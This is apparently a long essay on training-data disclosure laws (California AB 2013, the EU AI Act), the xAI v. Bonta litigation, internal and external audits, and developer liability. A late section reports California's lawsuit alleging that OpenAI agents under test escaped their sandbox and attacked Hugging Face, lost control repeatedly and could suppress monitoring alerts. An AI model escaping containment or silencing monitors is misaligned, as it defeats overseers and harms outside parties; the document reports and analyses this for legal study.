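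Developers can afford to test many of these choices before choosing a corpus. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time, which would cost $40,000 at $2 an hour. The large companies could run such tests on much bigger models, and some may already do so. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of an open model (Fortune, 2025), but O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies "are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything."

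## Laws that require disclosure of training data

Until recently, developers decided for themselves how much to reveal about their training data, and the leading companies revealed little. Two laws now require some disclosure, though much less than a datasheet would provide. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of the data behind their systems, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has required a summary for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026.

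### California's AB 2013

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system for the public or substantially modifies one. It covers every release since 1 January 2022, whether free or paid. The developer must post documentation of the training data on its website before making a system available to Californians, and again before each update that materially changes the system's function or performance, which can include retraining or fine-tuning.

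The definition of a developer includes many companies that have never trained a model from scratch. The hypothetical broadband company that fine-tuned a chatbot on 5,000 customer dialogues would probably have to publish a summary of its training data if it had customers in California. In *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), the lawyers Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal advise companies to determine whether they count as developers and to audit where their training data came from. The duty covers data "used by the developer", which suggests that the broadband company could describe its dialogues and leave the original model's corpus to whoever trained that model.

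The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a range will do
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of labels or, for unlabelled data, the general characteristics
5. whether the datasets include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
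6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers rather than individuals
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise processed them, and for what purpose
10. when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
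12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

A developer can apparently answer several of these questions with a single word. For a large web crawl, the truthful answer to the questions about copyright and personal information is almost always "yes", so a reader learns very little from it.

The law's definition of training includes testing, validation and fine-tuning. A collection of people's ratings of a chatbot's answers would therefore count as a dataset, and the chatbot's developer would have to describe the labels. A program that scores a model's attempts during reinforcement learning is not a dataset, and none of the law's twelve topics clearly covers it.

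The law exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is operating aircraft in the national airspace, and those developed for national security or defence and supplied only to a federal body. It does not exempt small companies or models that anyone can download.

AB 2013 contains no penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a state Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over any unlawful business practice and seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue under it only if the violation cost them money or property. An author who only wants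 to know whether a model was trained on her novel would struggle to show such a loss, so enforcement depends mainly on the attorney general and other public prosecutors. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) notes that, as of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a training data summary must be.

### The European summary

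Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. The provider is the organisation that places the model on the European market. Providers of free, open-source models have to publish the summary too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if its changes took more than a third as much computing power as the original training.

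The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning and other post-training, and has three parts.

The first part identifies the provider and the model and gives general facts about the data. For text, the provider picks one of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. A corpus at the top of the middle band is 10,000 times larger than one at the bottom. The provider also describes the types of content and the languages, and gives the date it last acquired data.

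The second part lists sources. Providers must name every public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data they used of that kind. They must also state whether they licensed private datasets, used their customers' data or trained on synthetic data, and name any commercially available models that generated the synthetic data. If they crawled the web, they must name their crawlers, describe how these behaved and when they ran, and list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

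In the last part, which covers processing, providers describe how they respected website owners' refusals to allow text and data mining and how they removed illegal content.

The list of domains is the most useful element for an outsider. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus drew on about 15.9 million websites, so a provider that crawled a similar collection would list roughly 1.6 million names, or 10% of the total. A newspaper or a forum could quickly search the list for its own name. The owner of a small blog might well not find it there even if the provider had crawled it, because the other 90% of domains stay off the list.

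Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of their training data, so those that have not yet published one are not breaking the rules.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the European duty. It can demand documents, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, and he takes the requests to mean that it now expects finished documentation. Providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk received extra questions. The Office has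 also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints, so members of the public who doubt a summary can report it.

Regulators can see more than the public. Most providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It describes how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered their data, and how they checked for unsuitable sources and bias. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless their models pose systemic risk.

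### How much of a datasheet the laws require

Eight questions from the datasheet give an idea of how much the two laws leave out of public view.

| Datasheet question | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| For what purpose did the makers create the dataset? | Partly: how it furthers the system's purpose | No |
| How many instances are there? | Yes, as a range | Yes, in very wide bands |
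| Does the dataset identify subpopulations? | No | No, though providers describe the languages |
| Who collected the data, and how much were they paid? | No | Partly: crawlers' names, but nothing on pay |
| Over what period did collection take place? | Yes | Yes for crawled data; otherwise the latest date |
| Did the people concerned consent? | No; only whether there is personal information | No; only how the provider respected website owners' refusals |
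| Is the processing software available? | No; only whether and why the developer processed the data | No; only measures on refusals and illegal content |
| Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | No | No |

The laws mostly require companies to disclose facts they could count, date or look up in their purchasing records. They don't require information about consent or pay, which outsiders can rarely reconstruct later.

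Work on a datasheet should begin before any data collection, but a developer can meet the California deadline by writing its summary the day before release. Still, a company that knows it will have to disclose collection dates and sources has a reason to start recording them, which would reduce documentation debt even if nobody read the summary.

### What OpenAI and xAI have published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries under AB 2013 around the time of the first deadline. Sokhansanj found both summaries general, especially OpenAI's. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few broad kinds: public material from the internet, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. In court,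 xAI called its document a "high-level, limited disclosure" that it had posted as a precaution.

*Popular AI* considers what an illustrator could learn about whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. A good summary of the training data might name a dataset and its collection period, so she could check whether her drawing was online at the time and whether the dataset contains it. But "public internet data" does not name a dataset, so she would learn only that her drawing might have been used, which she presumably suspected already.

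Other people would learn even less. A ChatGPT user can find out that OpenAI trains on some user data, but not whether it used her conversations. A researcher could not find out how much African American English the corpus contains, or whether a filter removed most of it. Someone comparing two chatbots would have trouble telling them apart by their disclosures, since almost any large developer could truthfully list the same sources.

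The European format should give the illustrator a better chance. If she has her own website, she can look for it in the list of domains, and if the company used a well-known public dataset, she can search that dataset. Neither check would work if the only copy of her drawing in the corpus came from a small site that had reposted it.

### Disclosure without a legal duty

Some companies disclose much more than they have to. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored how much 13 companies disclosed shortly before AB 2013 took effect. They used 100 indicators, each specifying a piece of information and what counts as adequate disclosure of it. Twelve indicators concern how a company acquired its data, three how it processed them, and five the properties of the resulting data, such as size and mix of languages. Some of these go beyond both laws,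 covering, for example, the instructions that data workers received and what a company paid for licensed data.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, Wan and colleagues used AI agents to search for public information and reviewed the findings by hand. They also let companies respond and improve their disclosures, and companies that engaged more scored considerably higher.

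The average score was 37 in 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, because Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But long-standing participants also scored lower, with Meta down by 29 points, Mistral by 37 and OpenAI by 14. Some had stopped publishing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for instance, reported its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

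Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its models. Dodge and colleagues could measure that overlap for C4 because they had the corpus.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result is strong evidence that a large company can disclose this much. It is weaker evidence about how much disclosure would hurt OpenAI or Google, since IBM sells mainly to businesses and does not compete with them in the same way to build the most advanced models. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies.

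### *xAI v. Bonta*

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relies on three parts of the US Constitution.

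xAI first argues that the law takes its trade secrets without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property. The Supreme Court has held that a trade secret can be property. xAI says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because rivals do not know them. In its example, most developers of a legal chatbot would think to use documents from the courts' websites, but one that also found a less obvious source would have an advantage until competitors learned of it. xAI began work in 2023, before the bill was introduced, and says it had no reason to expect that California would make it publish such details.

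xAI's second argument is that the law compels it to speak. American courts apply tests of different strictness to laws that compel speech, and the choice of test often decides the case. xAI wants strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass. It requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. xAI compares AB 2013 with a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, which a federal appeals court had treated as subject to strict scrutiny. It also argues that AB 2013 discriminates by viewpoint, because it exempts systems with favoured purposes and because its supporters hoped that disclosure would expose bias.

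xAI's third argument is that AB 2013 is vague. The law does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it cannot tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

California replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), the state argued that the required information is factual and commercial, and that the statute gives companies enough guidance. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that, on appeal, the state called the summaries "classic commercial speech" because they help people choose between products. The government has more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political speech.

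Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* summarises his reasoning on trade secrets: xAI had not shown that it had any unusual dataset or process that a summary would expose, and a company can sue for compensation afterwards if the state does take its property. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

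On speech, his ruling favored the state less strongly than the headlines suggested. In the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces, Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. A person might reasonably want to know whether a model had trained on medical data before asking it medical questions. But he also said that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, though not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Evidence at trial might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers.

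Bernal rejected the vagueness argument more firmly. The law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a list of twelve topics, and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He left open what the law means by data used in "development" as opposed to "training". The distinction could matter a good deal, since a developer may test many datasets that never go into the released model.

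xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. Several outside groups filed briefs for California. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label and asks for the most lenient test, which allows the government to require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported a relaxed test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains its view that a few large companies control information about systems the public increasingly depends on, and that disclosure laws can loosen that control.

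Popular AI reports that at the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force in the meantime. The appeal decides only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but the reasoning could affect other laws. Sokhansanj warns that courts accepting xAI's compelled-speech theory could endanger disclosure rules in finance, health and environmental protection, as well as newer AI laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, which concerns the safety of the most advanced models, would be less exposed to the trade-secrets argument because it lets companies redact trade secrets.

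xAI's case contains a tension. Its motion insists that a model is only as good as its data, and that the sources are valuable enough for rivals to copy. It also insists that the same information is worthless to consumers. Both could be true if only experts can interpret the information. But experts write reviews, advise hospitals and testify to legislatures, and a consumer can benefit from a summary without ever opening it.

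xAI is on firmer ground when it says that tests of a finished model tell users more than a list of inputs. In the filtering experiments, a description of the corpus was often a poor guide to how the model would behave. A buyer with time to read only one document should probably choose a good set of test results. But no test can tell the illustrator anything about her drawing, which is a reason to publish both.

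California could most easily defeat the trade-secrets claim by accepting that broad summaries like OpenAI's comply with the law. Sokhansanj notes that this would greatly weaken xAI's argument that compliance destroys valuable secrets. But it would also mean that the law requires little more than companies have already published. If the state later demanded enough detail to help the illustrator, xAI could bring a much stronger case. The comparison with ingredient labels is weak for a similar reason, because a food label names specific ingredients such as peanuts, while the current summaries use categories as broad as "plants, animal products and additives".

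### Why the data were chosen, and whose they are

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that even a full account of what is in a dataset would leave out why it is there. He says that people build datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and that documents written afterwards make these decisions seem like the only ones possible. He gives web crawlers as an example. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own, but outsiders do not know how the crawlers find pages or which pages they collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language institutions, but people cannot contest a choice if they do not know that a company made it.

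Orr is right about the published summaries, but AB 2013 requires developers to give some reasons. They must explain how their datasets serve the system's purpose and why they cleaned them. However, one vague sentence seems to be enough. "We removed offensive material to improve safety" would be a true explanation of the word list that Google's researchers applied to C4, but it would not tell readers that the list had removed so much African American English.

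That example also suggests a limit to Orr's remedy. Dodge and colleagues found the damage by examining the data, without needing to know the researchers' reasons. A longer account of those reasons would probably not have mentioned a side effect the researchers had not noticed. For this kind of harm, giving auditors access to the data would help more than requiring better explanations. Reasons matter more when the choice was deliberate, as when a company licenses one archive and not another. The documentation European providers keep for the AI Office covers how they selected data, so a regulator may be able to ask Orr's questions even though the public cannot see the answers.

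The opposite objection is that developers cannot practicably give much more detail. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), which Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February, drew this objection. Early versions would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they used to train their models and to answer owners who asked about their own works. Opponents, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that this standard was impossible to meet and that small developers would suffer most.

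A legal duty to catalogue every work in a training set would be very hard to meet. Copyright arises automatically when somebody writes a page or takes a photograph, most owners never register it, and no complete list of works exists. The same photograph may appear on a hundred sites under different names. Checking every page by hand would be far too expensive and would still often fail to identify the owner.

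It is much weaker against a duty to answer individual requests, because then the owner supplies the work and the developer only has to search for it. The stored hashes that LAION used to look for abuse images could also find exact copies of an illustrator's drawing. For text, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace in 2025, a tool that takes a passage written by one of its models and finds word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens of training data within seconds. A company could offer authors the same kind of search without publishing its corpus or its list of sources, which should ease the concern about trade secrets. But a company that expects copyright lawsuits may have other reasons to refuse.

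Such a search would miss paraphrases and heavily edited copies, and a match would not prove who owns the work. It would also help only people who have something specific to search for, so it would not help an applicant whose prospects suffer because a model associates her dialect with less prestigious jobs.

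## Holding developers and deployers responsible for harm

A company can publish every summary that California and the EU require without anyone questioning it about them. Publication alone does not meet the definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which requires a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Judging conduct also requires a standard, which Bovens leaves implicit.

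A datasheet names the actor and gives part of the explanation, but it lacks the other elements of accountability. Usually nobody is obliged to write one, and readers cannot demand a better answer when one is evasive. The questions cover only facts, so a datasheet also provides no standard for judging the answers. A conference that rejects papers over poor documentation comes closer to accountability, because it can judge the answers and impose a consequence. Bovens treats transparency as only a precondition for accountability, since information can be public without any particular forum examining it.

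The consequences can be informal. Bad publicity was enough to make LAION withdraw its LAION-5B dataset after Thiel reported that it contained links to abuse images. But he could investigate only because the dataset was public, and the largest developers do not publish their datasets.

### Internal audits

An audit adds someone whose job is to question the answers. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out an audit procedure that companies can follow before releasing a product. Most of the team, including Mitchell and Gebru, worked at Google. They illustrate the procedure with two imaginary products: a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

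1. Scoping: the auditors read the product plan and the company's ethical principles. They then write an ethical review and a social impact assessment, which cover who might suffer and how badly.
2. Mapping: they record who built each part, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis. This is a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. The booth might not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a straight face. A false alarm from the screening tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead.
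3. Artifact collection: the auditors check that the necessary documents exist, including a datasheet and a model card. If any are missing, they can require the product team to write them. The booth's datasheet shows that 77.8% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. Testing: they try inputs chosen to provoke the failures on their list, then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
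5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical devices. The booth might go ahead with more varied training data and an opt-in screen, while the company might cancel the screening tool.

The procedure gives a datasheet a reader who can act on it, but it takes place entirely inside one company. Developers answer to managers, who judge the work by the company's own principles and can delay or cancel a launch. Raji and colleagues admit that the field has no agreed thresholds, such as for how far error rates may differ between groups. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that audits can turn into reputation management.

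Gebru's departure from Google later in 2020 followed a dispute over a research paper rather than a product audit, but auditors employed by the company they audit face the same pressure.

Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models tries to settle who inside a company is accountable. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This makes it harder for departments to shift responsibility to one another.

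### The case for outside auditors

Outside auditors do not depend on the company for their careers, but they usually see much less. Raji and colleagues note that they can often examine only a system's outputs, and only after its release. Working from outputs alone, Joy Buolamwini and Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, but they could not see the training data that might have explained the difference.

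Partial access also limits audits. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the published part of a social media platform's code and listed the points where the auditors needed undisclosed settings or an engineer to question. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors of AI systems should also be able to inspect a model's internal workings and related documents.

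Companies object that giving auditors access would expose trade secrets and personal data. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) proposed that developers show sensitive material to independent parties under a non-disclosure agreement. This seems a sensible answer to the objection about secrecy, but it leaves open who can compel a company to give auditors access and who acts on a bad result.

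### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The chatbot's reply linked to a page explaining that the airline did not allow applications after travel. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles certain claims of up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

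The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. Air Canada had to owe Moffatt a duty of care, which it did because he was its customer. Its statement had to be untrue or misleading, and an Air Canada employee had conceded by email that it was. The airline also had to have been careless, and Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

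Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called this argument remarkable. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

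He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His figures for fares and taxes actually add up to C$670.88, so two small slips in the arithmetic cost Moffatt C$20.)

Nobody had to explain how the chatbot worked. Air Canada provided no information about it, and the conversation took place 19 days before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. A datasheet would have made no difference, because Moffatt had a screenshot, a receipt and a company that was easy to find, and he did not need to know who had supplied the software.

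The small-claims decision does not bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman calls it an incremental step from earlier cases on pre-programmed tools, which seems right. But the decision rejects the most convenient excuse a deployer could offer, and California has since barred that excuse by statute.

### AB 316 and the autonomy defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted".

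AB 316 is narrow. It does not make anyone liable, so the plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Suppose the broadband company's chatbot tells a customer to unplug his router, which also connects his medical alarm, and he then falls and cannot call for help. The company cannot defend itself by saying that the chatbot acted on its own. It can argue that the model's developer was at fault, that the customer would have been hurt anyway, or that no reasonable company could have foreseen such an answer. The last argument is close to blaming the chatbot, but it requires the company to defend its own conduct, including what it tested and what it knew.

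### The revised Product Liability Directive

Under the EU's product liability rules, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Directive 2024/2853 updates the 1985 rules and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can also be liable.

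The directive also helps claimants with evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant material, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions, and good records would help.

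Manufacturers can still escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A developer might use it when a model behaves in ways the developer did not expect. But the defence depends on what anyone knew, not just the developer, so published research on the same problem in other models would undermine it.

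The directive's main limitation is that it covers only some kinds of damage. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone, so Moffatt would get nothing. ActuIA makes the same point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

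A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to prove fault in cases like these. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over bringing such rules back. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents have also raised the question of who is responsible for harm a system causes during testing. The product liability rules probably do not cover a model that its developer has never put on the market, and even if they did, a company whose servers such a model attacks could not claim under them.

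### Deleting models and paying for books

Compensation lets a company keep what it gained by misusing data. The US Federal Trade Commission has sometimes required companies to delete models built with misused data. In 2021 it reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' photos to develop face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement imposed a similar requirement on the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

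This is a strong deterrent, because a company that loses its model loses the money it spent on training, but it is hard to apply to a large language model. If 1,000 unlawfully obtained pages are among the billions in a corpus, deleting the whole model would be a disproportionate punishment, and nobody has a reliable way to remove only what the model learned from those pages. Both orders came from settlements, so no court tested them. Such orders also depend on someone knowing which data went into which model, which is one of the better practical arguments for keeping provenance records.

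In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, book authors won a settlement from Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to delete any models.

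American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work when the infringement is wilful. For 480,000 works, that is $360 million to $72 billion, which helps explain why Anthropic settled after winning on the question of training. The settlement covered only books with copyrights registered in time, so many authors whose work was in the pirated files received nothing.

The case depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books. A datasheet includes questions about how data was collected, and a truthful answer would have named the pirate libraries. That information would have been useful to authors, but it would also have given Anthropic's lawyers a good reason to advise against publishing the datasheet.

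### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest test of developer liability so far is a lawsuit unrelated to training data. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI because agents under test had escaped their isolated environment that July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law. The state also expects to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce AB 2013. A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

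California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for testing, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

The complaint describes the models as unpredictable and the attack as predictable, and both can be true. A farmer who leaves a gate open can foresee an accident without knowing which cow will wander onto the road or which car will hit it. Negligence law generally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, not its details. If courts apply the same reasoning here, a developer could not escape responsibility merely because nobody programmed the attack.

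California adds that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The admission supports the claim about July only if enough of those cases came earlier, but it strengthens the argument for a court order now. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. This complaint about fairness has some force, but it also suggests that the danger was well known.

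Public nuisance suits have a mixed record. California won one against former makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against an opioid manufacturer in 2021, holding that the state had extended nuisance law too far. Such a suit appeals to California because the state does not have to find individual victims or wait for a worse attack. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes a more conventional case, over harm to ChatGPT users, that adds negligence and strict liability claims.

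### Where liability fails

Moffatt could point to the sentence that misled him. Many people harmed by a language model cannot show that it made the difference. Suppose that an employer's screening software rejects 60% of applicants who write in standard American English and 72% of equally qualified applicants who write in African American English. If $r_0$ is the lower rate and $r_1$ the higher one, the chance that dialect caused any particular rejection in the second group is

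$$\frac{r_1-r_0}{r_1}=\frac{72-60}{72}\approx 17\%$$

A civil court normally requires proof that the alleged cause more likely than not produced the harm. On these figures, dialect explains one rejection in six, but it would have to more than double the rejection rate before any single applicant could win. Discrimination law can help because it accepts statistics about groups as evidence. In 2025 a federal judge in California let applicants over 40 pursue a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications. An applicant rejected over dialect would have to connect the pattern of rejections to race.

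Other harms are too large for the company responsible to pay for. A company with $2 billion in assets might run a 1% risk each year of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $20 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on preventing the disaster. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for nuclear power, up to the limit of what insurers can pay. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. Only prevention helps, though, with a catastrophe that kills very large numbers of people.

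When small losses are spread over many people, a company can avoid paying for most of the harm it causes because few people claim. Moffatt spent 15 months recovering C$812. If a chatbot cost 100,000 customers $20 each, they would lose $2 million in total, but if only 50 of them claimed, the company would pay $1,000. Class actions and public prosecutors exist partly for this reason. They can do little when a reader absorbs a stereotype, since that reader has no legal claim and may never notice.

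Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk and that the company supervised its drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

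A clerk who has to approve 300 machine-written replies an hour is in a similar position. AB 316 does not stop a company from blaming the clerk, because it lets the company present evidence that someone else was at fault. A court would need to know how much time and authority the clerk had to correct the software.

### When documents become evidence

Most of these cases depend on company records. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to keep everything relating to the July incident. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena later that month.

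Boone reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's published disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, along with its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that looks for dangers and writes them down creates proof that it knew about them, which can turn an accident into negligence, or negligence into grounds for punitive damages. The design history file that Raji and colleagues recommend would therefore be very useful to an opposing lawyer. Other developers will have noticed this risk, and may investigate less, put less in writing, or have their lawyers commission audits to try to keep the results confidential.

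Withholding evidence can also count against a company. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on or evidence of the correct fare, and Rivers held both omissions against it. The European presumption of defect puts similar pressure on manufacturers. California accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. These rules are less effective when nobody made a record in the first place.

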